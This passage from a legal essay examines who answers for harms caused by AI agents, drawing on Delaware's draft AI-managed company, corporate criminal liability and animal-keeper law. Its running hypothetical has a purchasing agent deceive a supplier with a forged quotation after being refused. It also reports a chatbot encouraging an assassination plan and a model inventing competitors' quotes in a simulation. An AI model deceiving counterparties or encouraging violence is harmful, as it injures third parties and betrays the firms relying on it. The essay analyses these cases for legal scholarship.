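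Arbel and colleagues call this reasoning "purely pragmatic", claiming only that treating agents as goal-seeking is the best way to predict and change what they do. They also compare agents to employees. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, they argue, nobody would accept a law under which only Wal-Mart could be held responsible, because the employee knew the plan and the company often could not have known it.

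The case for thin identity is strong, and a certificate would be worth having even if nobody cared about deterring AI systems. The case for thick identity depends on a prediction about a market that does not exist yet. Competition would reward A-corps that keep their money, including any that cheat without getting caught. An undetected forgery would have left an A-corp £40,000 richer. The A-corp also deliberately gives an agent something to lose, so Kolt's worry about conflicts of interest applies. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. It helps to show that present models can respond, but it doesn't answer Schmitz and Bryson's objection that an update could remove the response.

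Compensation requires much less than deterrence. A judgment against an A-corp would compensate Garside even if the agents running it were indifferent to the loss, as long as its account held enough money.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may be the first place to try letting an AI agent serve as a company's legally recognised manager. State officials have been working on the proposal, and the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026. No legislator had introduced it by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

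The new entity would be an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, sue and be sued in its own name, and do whatever its stated business required. "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do," the proposal's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware. The agent would run the business and would have to document each action in a signed record.

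Each AIC would have exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. During the trial the owner would have to be an entity organised under Delaware law, and one AIC could not own another. The owner would have to put in cash at the start and keep the company "adequately capitalized". That means, among other things, that the AIC can pay its debts as they fall due, that its assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and that it holds at least that amount in cash or the equivalent. Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum.

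The AICs would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from specified rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. A committee with ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, would approve applicants, who would have to swear that they could terminate the agent. An AIC could do business only with other organisations, not individual consumers. It would have to tell each organisation beforehand that the law protects its owner from liability and that the state does not endorse the test. The Secretary of State could suspend a test on reasonable grounds and order the company dissolved.

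One short provision of the draft addresses the problem of the missing guilty mind. It presumes that an AI agent knows any fact that it possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training, and that the AIC knows the same facts. It also presumes that the agent intended every act it took and every consequence that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin would presume intent in much the same way, but the draft places the responsibility on a company with a limited fund.

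In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, a commentary for Fortune, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that an AIC, a company managed by an AI agent, would give people a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from, and would make the agent's conduct traceable. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai. Nay also co-wrote *The Phantom Agent*, which argued for recognising an AI system's intent without making the system a legal person. The AIC is arguably consistent with that, since the company would be the legal person and the agent would only manage it.

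### Who pays when the company cannot

An AIC would pay its own debts, and its owner would not owe them merely because it was the owner. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted, the owner would also not be liable merely because the AIC was its agent or instrument. These protections would not cover an owner that used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or that let it do business the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft's definition of a wilful violation includes conduct that the violator should have known was of a prohibited kind. Owners would also remain liable under other law for their own conduct, such as careless supervision.

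The draft seems to conflict with itself on how far it protects an AIC's owner. The owner must keep adding capital "as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor may enforce that duty. A large court judgment could leave the AIC undercapitalised and oblige the owner to make up the difference, which would come close to making the owner pay the judgment. But under another section, the owner does not have to pay the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the owner. If the duty to add capital prevails, the owner has little protection. Otherwise, victims of an AIC can collect only what it holds, plus whatever they can recover by proving a case against the owner.

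Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the shield is too generous and insufficiently justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to ask for documents, including safety assessments and details of the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter, and the bill will probably reach the legislature in 2027.

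The question about industry involvement is fair. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that the official who would run the scheme promoted it with the founder of a firm in the business. Patibanda-Sanchez has also pointed to the formation fees that AICs would bring in, and corporate taxes and fees already supply about a third of Delaware's revenue. The same official would chair the committee, set the minimum capital and be able to suspend tests. Records that participants gave the state would be exempt from public disclosure, and nobody could appeal the committee's decisions under the state's Administrative Procedures Act. A supervised trial would still test the idea better than a general statute, but outsiders would learn much of what happened only from the committee's own reports.

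### A shield with a small fund behind it

Critics worried about liability shields well before Delaware's draft. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the People*, accept that legislators could make machines legal persons but argue that they shouldn't, because people could use such persons to escape the consequences of their own conduct, and a victim could win a case against an entity that had no money to pay. Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an ordinary legal person through which governments supported the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, and in 1989 the House of Lords held that the states did not owe the Council's debts because the Council was a separate legal person.

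A liability shield also weakens the owner's reason to prevent harm. Suppose that an AIC holds £50,000, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that its agent causes a loss of £1 million. A safeguard that would prevent this costs £2,000 a year, and is worth buying because the expected loss is £10,000 a year. But an owner who can lose only the £50,000 has an expected loss of £500 a year, and saves money by going without the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A victim could still argue that the owner was careless not to buy the safeguard, but the new entity was supposed to spare victims from having to prove carelessness.

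Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, but Zucca, another critic, points out that it may not be enough because many thinly funded entities may share one model's defects. Suppose an insurer covers 500 of these companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims a year, and £12 million would cover them in all but roughly one year in 500. If all 500 run on the same model and a single defect makes them fail together, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £500 million in the other. Ordinary firms can fail together too, but they don't usually all have the same manager. Delaware's minimum capital rule applies to each company separately, and it would need to take account of which model each one uses.

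Other critics worry more about power than about unpaid debts. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, tie natural personhood to consciousness and warn against machine corporations. Their warning applies to an AIC even though nobody claims that it is a natural person, because a company that needs no human manager can accumulate property and influence whether or not anything in it is conscious. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) makes a political objection, that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges while avoiding accountability.

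The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that lawmakers should ban algorithms from running businesses, because such businesses would be mostly useful for crime. One concern was that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can control access to their markets and to computing power, and that without registered entities the same agents would still act, but nobody would be named as responsible for them. This reply holds only if registration is compulsory, because a voluntary system would attract careful owners but not fraudsters. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would be insufficient.

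Lawrence Solum, an American legal scholar, considered early on whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, he rejected the analogy between AI systems and companies because corporations still seemed to need human beings' rights and property. Delaware's draft is partly consistent with this objection, because an AIC must dissolve if it has no owner, and its owner can dissolve it at any time. These rules should reassure people who fear companies with no humans behind them, but they also exclude ownerless agents, for which Leibo and colleagues find personhood most useful.

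### States that have ruled it out

Several American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather, among other things. By contrast, *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June.

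Such bans may not stop an AIC from doing business in Idaho. American states generally recognise companies formed in other states, and the AIC's lawyers could argue that the company is the legal person and the agent merely works for it. An opponent could point out that Delaware's draft counts an AI agent as a "person" when referring to the manager. The bans apply most clearly in the ultimate-value context, where they would stop a court from giving an AI system rights of its own. They were not written with limited liability in mind, and a legislature worried about liability shields would do better to regulate those shields directly.

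### Garside against the agent's company

Suppose that English law had adopted Delaware's rules, and that Pryce had bought its oak through an AIC that held £50,000 in cash and was managed by the purchasing agent. Garside would have a good claim for deceit. The agent wrote the false quotation, so the law would presume that it knew the quotation was false. A prudent person could have foreseen that Garside would believe the quotation and lower its price, so the law would presume that the agent intended this. Because the agent acted for the AIC, the AIC would probably have to pay the £40,000. Garside would not need to show that a human lied or that the agent felt anything.

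If the AIC held only £10,000, the outcome would depend on how a court resolved the conflict over the owner's duty to add capital. If the court upheld the shield, Garside would be £30,000 short unless it could prove that Pryce had been careless, which is roughly its position today. Pryce might also keep the benefit of the fraud if the AIC had passed the cheap oak on to it at cost.

The entity would leave Garside better off than current English law does, but mainly because of the presumptions about knowledge and intent and the money set aside. A legislature could provide both without creating a new legal person. It could attribute the agent's lies to the firm that uses it, as the law already does with an employee's lies, and require the firm to insure against them. Garside could then recover from everything Pryce owns. When a known and solvent firm is behind the agent, putting a separate company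 between them mostly protects the firm. The argument for a legal entity is much stronger when nobody can identify the people behind an agent, but someone must still have put money in its account before the harm occurs.

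## Whether corporate criminal liability shows that a mind is unnecessary

Pryce Joinery has no mind of its own either, yet a prosecutor can charge it with fraud. Gervais and Nay treat corporate convictions as proof that criminal law long ago stopped requiring every defendant to have a mind. If they are right, an AI system's lack of a mind seems a poor reason to excuse it. But courts have several ways of attributing a guilty mind to a company, and most require finding one in a person first.

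### Borrowing a mind from the staff

Under the American federal rule, a company has the intent of any employee who commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In the leading case, *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the railway's traffic managers had paid secret rebates to sugar shippers, which was a federal offence. Companies already had to pay damages for wrongs their employees committed on the job, even against express orders, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Congress to extend this liability to crime. The rule treats one employee's mind as the company's, and that employee can be quite junior. Under the Model Penal Code's stricter version, only high officials count.

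The rule does not make Pryce liable, because Hatch never meant to deceive Garside. The agent meant to, in the functional sense, but it is not an employee whose mental state the law can attribute to Pryce.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the courts went further and added up what different employees knew. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions above $10,000, and it reported none of these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeal court approved, reasoning that a company could otherwise avoid knowing things by dividing up its work. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) reads the doctrine more narrowly,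 as a way of treating an organisation as if it knew what it had culpably kept itself from learning. Not every court accepts the doctrine. In 2010 a federal appeal court in Washington refused to let pooled knowledge prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

The doctrine pools what employees know but not what they intend, so two employees with innocent purposes do not give a company a guilty one. In the bank's case the jury still had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully, which it could infer from flagrant indifference to the reporting rule. At Pryce there was no knowledge to pool, because nobody knew even part of the story behind the quotation. That story was in the log on Ostler's servers, and the doctrine does not pool information stored by software.

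English law traditionally looked for much more senior people. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop ran out of washing powder at the advertised low price, an assistant put out full-price packs, and the manager failed to notice. A customer paid too much. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the shop manager was another person, because only the company's directing mind and will counted as the company itself. This meant its directors and anyone to whom they had handed full control of part of their work. The rule favours large firms, whose directors work far from the shop floor, over firms like Pryce, whose owner probably sits a few yards from Hatch.

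The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the test for economic crimes. A company now commits the offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant part in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. A clause in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends the rule to all crimes. In a firm of twelve, the person who does all the buying might well qualify as a senior manager. That would still not help a prosecutor, because the Act only adds to the people whose guilt counts as the company's, and in this example none of those people is guilty.

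The same Act created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, for which the company's state of mind hardly matters. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a fraud intended to benefit it, even if nobody in charge knew, unless it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. Pryce is far too small for the offence to apply. The offence also requires a person to have committed a fraud, and software is not a person in law.

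The same difficulty has come up in a real case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he was an assassin and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. The sentencing judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. A human friend who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. Under the borrowing rules, the company behind the chatbot could be guilty as an accessory only through someone there who meant to encourage him, and nothing suggests there was one.

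### Reading a mind from how a firm runs

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company can have the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it authorised or permitted the offence. The Code lists four ways to prove that it did. Two depend on what the board or a senior manager did. The other two let a prosecutor look beyond individuals to the "corporate culture", which covers the firm's policies, rules, practices and attitudes. The prosecutor can show that the culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Evidence of how people ran the firm, such as manuals, bonus schemes and unanswered complaints, therefore takes the place of evidence of a mind. Prosecutors have seldom relied on these provisions, so it is unclear how much proof a court would want.

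It is hard to condemn Pryce's culture on one incident. Leaving the agent unsupervised looks like carelessness about honesty, which falls short of tolerating fraud. There is also a technical obstacle, because the Code attributes an act to a company when an employee, agent or officer performs it. A court would have to decide whether software can be an "agent" or whether a company acts directly through its machines.

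Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, goes further with a model she calls *systems intentionality*. She argues that a company's systems, policies and practices embody its own state of mind, so a court can read the company's intentions and knowledge directly from them, rather than using them only as evidence of what someone inside was thinking. Suppose a bank keeps charging dead customers for financial advice. A court looking for a guilty employee might find only clerks who never saw the accounts and programmers who left years ago. Under Bant's model, the court would ask what such a charging system is set up to achieve and why the bank kept it despite the complaints.

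The High Court of Australia gave the approach some support in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A college sold online courses that students paid for with government loans, and it used recruiters to find the students. In 2015 it stopped phoning new students to check that they were suitable and understood the debt. It also stopped withdrawing students before the debt fell on them if they had not started studying. Enrolments rose, and many people were left owing money for courses they never took. The Court judged the college by the system it had chosen to run and held that it had engaged in unconscionable conduct. Justice Edelman's separate judgment drew on Bant's work.

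The decision is weaker support than it looks. It was a civil case under consumer law, and the statute does not require proof that the company intended to exploit anyone. The Court also upheld the personal liability of the acting chief executive, who had been knowingly involved, so the judges did not have to decide whether a company can have a guilty intention when everyone in it is innocent.

Pryce would be a better test. Its buying system was an instruction to cut costs and software that could email suppliers, with no check on what the software sent. Bant's approach would probably treat the agent as part of that system, so that the agent's conduct could count as evidence of Pryce's own state of mind. None of the borrowing rules allows this. But a system's purpose shows in what it does regularly, so one forgery that surprised everybody is weak evidence that Pryce had a system for deceiving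 suppliers, and somewhat better evidence that Pryce was indifferent to the risk.

Every one of these rules might catch Pryce if the facts were slightly different.

| Rule | What stands in for the company's mind | A change that could put Pryce at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's intent | The mind of any employee acting for the firm | Hatch reads the quotation, knows it is false and lets it go out |
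| Pooled knowledge | Facts known to different employees, added together | Hatch sees the quotation, and the bookkeeper knows that the rival sawmill closed last year |
| Directing mind | The mind of a director or someone with a director's powers | Pryce's owner tells Hatch to leave the forgery alone |
| Senior manager | The mind of anyone who runs a substantial part of the business | Hatch knows about the forgery, and a court finds that buying is a substantial part of the business |
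| Corporate culture | Policies, practices and attitudes | Staff joke about the agent's fake quotations and nobody objects |
| Systems intentionality | The firm's procedures, taken as a whole | Pryce learns of the forgery, leaves the settings as they are, and the agent does it again |

In the last two rows, nobody at Pryce has to have wanted to deceive a supplier. So the Australian approach suggests that a company can be guilty even if no individual in it is. But the company's guilt still depends on people, because a firm tolerates something only if the people in it do.

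### Companies as artificial agents

All these rules allow a company to be prosecuted. Extending them to an AI system requires showing that the two are alike in the way that matters. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that they are. He uses the same test as for free will, which is whether people need to see something as an agent to explain it well. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing beliefs and goals to them, and political scientists do the same with states, so he concludes provisionally that a company really is an agent, over and above its members. He suggests that it is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

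Formal results about voting show that a company's beliefs are not just a summary of its members' beliefs. Suppose a ferry company sails only if the doors are shut, the crew is rested and the weather is fair, and three managers vote on each point. One doubts that the doors are shut, another that the crew is rested, and the third that the weather is fair. Each is outvoted two to one, so the company accepts all three points and sails. If the ship sinks, the company will have acted on the conclusion that it should sail, which every manager rejected.

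List's real example is also a ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List would have held the company itself responsible. He agrees with Matthias that AI systems can produce similar gaps in responsibility. People would still answer for their parts in operating, authorising or designing the system, but he sees no guarantee that their combined responsibility would equal what a human wrongdoer would have borne.

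List argues that an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge right from wrong and respond to that judgment, has the information it needs, and has control over its choices. Causing harm for which nobody else can be blamed is not enough, since a hurricane does that and is not blameworthy. He thinks some companies meet the conditions because they have compliance departments and ethics committees through which outsiders can challenge what they do. Nothing in principle prevents a machine from meeting them too. List would have regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility for them.

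The purchasing agent would probably fail the first condition. Even if it could explain why forging a quotation is wrong, it sent the forgery, and List also requires an agent to respond appropriately to such judgments. Responsibility would then pass to a representative, presumably Pryce or Ostler. For systems like this one, List's proposal would direct responsibility back to people and companies that the law would have considered anyway.

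### A crime with nobody behind it

List says when an AI system could be responsible, and Abbott and Sarch ask whether the state should punish one. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program was given $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a Swiss gallery displayed until the police seized them along with the program. The people behind that project were easy to find, but Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call *Hard AI Crime*, where software does something that would be a crime if a person did it and no identifiable person is criminally culpable. For example, two expert programmers might each write code for a self-driving car, and the code might interact in a way that makes the car steer at people in striped shirts. If no reasonable person would have foreseen this, neither programmer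 has committed a crime.

The law can attribute a human's mental state to a company, but this approach fails for the Hard AI Crimes where Abbott and Sarch need it, because those crimes involve no guilty human whose mental state could be attributed to the AI system. Abbott and Sarch also consider strict liability offences that only an AI system could commit. But criminal law normally requires a voluntary act, so legislators would have to waive that requirement or give AI systems a duty that they could breach by failing to act. Convictions without fault might also weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express.

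Their most ambitious answer is to define mental states for machines directly. They argue that a defendant is culpable in the criminal law's sense if her conduct shows too little regard for legally protected interests, whatever she privately felt. A company meets this test if it carries on as before after its employees find that its factory's waste is seeping into a town's drinking water. A machine could meet it if its developers had equipped it to take account of people's interests and the law, but it acted as though neither mattered. On their account, a machine would intend a result if it watched for ways to make the result more likely and adjusted its behaviour accordingly.

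The forgery fits this definition quite well. The agent changed its approach after two refusals, and giving Garside a false belief was its means to a lower price. The only human failings involved were small, such as Hatch not thinking about method and Ostler not imagining a forgery. Abbott and Sarch think criminal law should not pursue such small lapses, because doing so would make it disturbingly invasive. So the forged quotation is arguably a minor Hard AI Crime.

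They show that punishing AI need not be incoherent, but they conclude that the law should not do it. Punishment might imply that AI systems are on a par with human beings and encourage claims to rights on their behalf. It would also require radical legal change, while modestly extending the criminal law that applies to people and expanding civil liability would achieve most of the same benefits.

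### Who feels the fine

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that comparing AI systems with companies cannot help settle whether an AI system could be morally responsible, because a company consists of people and acts only through them, and an AI system does neither. They leave that question open.

This matters, they argue, because fining a company can give its shareholders a reason to watch the board more closely, but an AI system has no members who could respond. Punishing a company also hurts someone, usually the shareholders, whereas punishing a self-driving car by infecting it with a virus would be like shooting arrows into the sky to punish it for a tornado. Finally, a company's members can change their minds. If every member of a racist company abandoned their racist beliefs, they would start to get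 rid of its racist policies, whereas a mortgage approval system built by a racist programmer would go on discriminating even after he had the same change of heart.

Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that companies are almost never responsible themselves. If the people who carried out a corporate act are to blame, the company has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do, like a person whose brain a neuroscientist has rewired. The argument seems too broad, since it would excuse almost every company for almost everything. As they say, it is a moral argument, and legislators have not accepted it as a basis for law.

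Bhargava and Velasquez argue that even if no individual is to blame, a company's bad attitudes do not show that the act was its own. They imagine a mafia boss who longs to kill a rival and is carrying his small son at a wedding. The child, playing with what he thinks is a toy gun, shoots the rival dead. The boss is not a murderer, because his wish did not cause the death. This argument is stronger, and it matters for applying Bant's model to Pryce. Even if Pryce's procedures did reveal a willingness to deceive suppliers, a court would need to know that this willingness produced the forgery. The problem does not arise for the agent itself, because its pursuit of a lower price did produce the email. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that an AI system may therefore be an easier candidate for responsibility than a company in this respect.

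The point about feeling the fine is less secure, because the people who feel it are often not the people who did wrong. A pension fund with a thousandth of the shares may barely notice, and the managers responsible may have left. Fines can still work on companies because they take money from people who can change how the company operates. A penalty on an AI system could work in the same way. Abbott and Sarch doubt that current systems would respond to punishment themselves, but point out that destroying a system would deprive its developers, owners or users of income and so encourage them to be more careful. Such losses also undermine Bhargava and Velasquez's claim that punishing an AI system could not harm innocent people. If a court ordered Ostler to switch off its purchasing software, 500 customers would have to find another way to buy their supplies.

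However, if we accept this reply, the comparison no longer shows most of what it was meant to show, because the court might as well fine Ostler if a penalty on the agent works only by costing Ostler money.

An objector could say that a company responds to reasons only because the people in it do. The best reply is List's, that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, and that other mechanisms might produce the same ability. If Pryce changes its buying policy after a court condemns the old one, Pryce has responded to the court, even though a person wrote the new policy. An AI system that reliably did the same would also meet List's condition, even without human parts. *How to Count AIs* argues similarly that a fine can obstruct an agent's goals whether or not the agent feels anything.

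List's reply seems right in principle, but it requires far more proof about a machine than about a company. A judge who fines Pryce needs no expert evidence that somebody there can read the judgment, dislikes losing money and can change the settings, because nearly all adults have these abilities and every company has adults in it. Somebody would have to test the purchasing agent for each ability, and Ostler could remove any of them in the next update, a possibility that worried Schmitz and Bryson.

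Corporate law also offers a more modest comparison. In Bant's model, the purchasing agent corresponds to Pryce's purchasing policy rather than to Pryce. A court can infer a company's intentions from its policies, and a policy that repeatedly produces fraud can help convict a company that retains it, but nobody suggests prosecuting the policy. The comparison holds while a firm is running the agent, but it would not hold for the ownerless system that Leibo and colleagues imagine, because there would be no firm whose intentions the system's conduct could reveal.

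## Whether animal law shows that a mind is not enough

Animals have minds of their own, but modern courts do not try them for anything. Anyone who thinks emotion, self-interest and theory of mind are together enough for responsibility has to explain why courts do not prosecute chimpanzees. A company, by contrast, can commit a crime although it has no mind apart from the people who work in it.

Animals have at least some of these capacities. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), a case about five zoo elephants, the Colorado Supreme Court described evidence from seven biologists that elephants have self-awareness, empathy and an awareness of death. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, cites experiments that found theory of mind in ravens and empathy in rats. Animals also show self-interest when they respond to penalties,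 as a dog does when it learns to stay off the sofa. Schmitz and Bryson think no one can guarantee that an AI system will respond to penalties.

### Tigers and horses

When an animal hurts someone, any legal responsibility usually falls on its keeper. In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* separates animals that belong to a dangerous species from those that don't. A dangerous species is one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. A tiger's keeper is liable for the damage it does, however good the cage, and has only a few defences, such as showing that the victim was wholly at fault or had accepted the risk.

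The keeper of a horse or a dog is liable without fault only if three conditions hold:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
2. That likelihood came from characteristics that the species does not normally have, or normally has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew about those characteristics.

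Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* sets out a similar pair of rules from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Owners of wild animals are strictly liable for physical harm. Owners of other animals are strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and that tendency causes the harm. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence, as the Washington Court of Appeals confirmed in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015).

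Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, examines the reasons for these rules. One is fairness. The few people who keep wild animals expose their neighbours to a danger that the neighbours do not impose in return, whereas dogs and cats are so common that their owners mostly expose one another to the same modest risk. Another is that courts find it hard to say whether someone was negligent to keep a dangerous animal at all, a question that strict liability makes the owner consider. On the fairness argument, an AI purchasing agent was more like a tiger when few firms had one, and becomes more like a dog as firms such as Garside get their own. The second argument does not weaken as the agents become common. Simons thinks that the reasons for strict liability support wider rules than the Restatement adopts, so extending them to software would not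 be a large step.

### A horse on the road

One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. Something that was never identified had frightened the horse and two others into pushing over an electric fence and a wooden one and running for about a mile. The trial judge decided that the horses' owners, the Henleys, had not been careless about the fencing.

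The Henleys still had to pay. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the case on the second condition. Bolting through fences is normal for horses only when something has badly frightened them, and the majority held that this was enough to meet the condition. The Henleys knew that horses behave like this. The vote was three to two, as Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports, and Lord Nicholls acknowledged that there were policy arguments on both sides. Perhaps people who choose to keep an animal they know is sometimes dangerous should bear the risk, or perhaps everyone should put up with the ordinary hazards of common animals. He thought Parliament should make that choice.

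A "known tendency" is a disposition observed in the animal and known to its keeper, so no judge had to decide what the horse wanted. The only mental state that matters is the keeper's knowledge. The keeper can be liable without having wanted the animal to do harm or having been careless about preventing it.

That knowledge has to be quite specific. In the Court of Appeal's *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021), Lisa Ford, a groom, was riding with a hunt when her horse reared and fell on her, breaking her pelvis in several places. The horse was dying, probably of heart failure. Her employer, who counted as its keeper, knew that horses rear when they are disobedient, but the judge found that he did not know a dying horse might do it, so he was not liable. It made no difference that the same horse had reared before and once thrown her. The trial judge used "disobedience" to mean only a horse's failure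 to do what its rider commands or expects. Like functional intent, the word described conduct without settling what the horse felt.

### Firms whose agents have and have not forged before

These rules would not help Garside as they stand, because software is not an animal and the American rules cover only physical harm. But a legislature could write similar rules for AI agents that also cover financial loss.

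Suppose it did, and suppose Pryce's agent had already sent a forged quotation to another supplier in March, after that supplier refused a discount. Hatch spotted it, apologised, and from then on read every email that mentioned a rival's price. In June a better forgery got past her and reached Garside. Pryce would owe the £40,000, however carefully Hatch had checked. Her knowledge of the first forgery would be enough, because she was the employee in charge of the agent. Garside would not have to prove that a director knew, as a prosecutor often must when charging a company.

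If the agent had never forged anything before, Garside would usually have to prove carelessness. Under *Mirvahedy*, Garside could instead try to show that purchasing agents in general forge quotations when suppliers turn them down, and that someone in charge of the agent at Pryce knew it. Andon Labs's finding that a leading model made up competitors' quotes would help show the first, but one simulated business is weak evidence of what is normal for a whole class of software. Knowledge would be harder to prove, since the buyer at a twelve-person joinery firm may not read AI evaluations. Under *Ford*, it would not be enough that Hatch knew agents sometimes get delivery dates wrong.

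| What had happened before | Under a copy of the Animals Act | Under a copy of the Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had forged a quotation after a refusal, and Hatch knew | Pryce pays | Pryce pays, if forging is abnormal for such agents |
| The agent had forged one, but nobody at Pryce had read the log | Doubtful, because the Act asks what the keeper knew | Pryce probably pays, if the log gave it reason to know |
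| The agent had never forged, but Hatch knew that such agents do so when refused | Pryce probably pays | Garside must prove carelessness |
| The agent had never forged, and Hatch knew of no such tendency | Garside must prove carelessness | Garside must prove carelessness |

The second row shows a weakness in any rule that depends on knowledge, because such a rule rewards a firm for not looking. The American phrase "reason to know" reduces the problem. A legislature could also treat a firm as knowing whatever is in its agent's log, much as Delaware's draft presumes that a company knows what its AI manager knows.

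In the third row, the American rule has an odd result. A fault that all purchasing agents share is not abnormal for the category, so the more agents committed forgery, the harder it would be to hold any one firm strictly liable, unless a court decided that the whole category was "wild". Much would depend on how courts drew the categories. The Washington Court of Appeals notes that the Restatement's comments suggest courts might one day look at particular genders within a species. With software, a court could compare the agent with all purchasing agents, with those built on the same underlying model, or with earlier versions of Ostler's product.

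### Pigs on trial

European courts once treated animals as wrongdoers. In 1386 a tribunal at Falaise in Normandy ordered a sow hanged for killing a child by tearing its face and arms. The executioner was to mangle her head and forelegs first, roughly matching the child's injuries. European Review of Books' *The art of losing* describes the case and adds that the Church excommunicated insects for destroying crops. As late as 1916, more than 2,500 people in Tennessee gathered to watch the hanging of Mary, an elephant that had killed her trainer.

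English law had a related device, the *deodand*, from the Latin for "to be given to God". If a cart or an ox killed someone, the Crown could claim it, though usually a coroner's jury valued it and the owner paid that sum instead. Alexander and colleagues say that medieval Europeans sometimes thought such things contained evil spirits, and that the deodand may be the origin of the modern lawsuit against a ship.

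*The art of losing*, written by a criminal lawyer, attributes the end of animal trials to the principle that only morally culpable human beings deserve a criminal conviction. The same principle protects children, people with serious mental illness and defendants who had no guilty mind. Courts can still order a dangerous dog to be destroyed, but they do so to protect the public.

This explanation makes animal law less helpful to opponents of inner-capacity criteria. Animal law shows that feelings and interests, even with some grasp of what others want, are not sufficient for responsibility. It does not show that the mind is irrelevant, because the reason for excusing a pig is a fact about its mind, namely that it cannot understand that killing a child is wrong. Animal law is an equal problem for anyone who would hold an AI system itself responsible because it acts independently. The Henleys'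 horses chose their own route to the main road with nobody directing them, yet the law charged the Henleys.

The deodand ended for more practical reasons. In the 1840s coroners' juries began to set large deodands on railway engines that had killed people, and the railway companies objected. Parliament abolished the deodand in 1846 and, in the same year, gave the families of people killed through someone else's wrong a right to damages, which helped them more than a forfeiture to the Crown.

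### Tommy the chimpanzee

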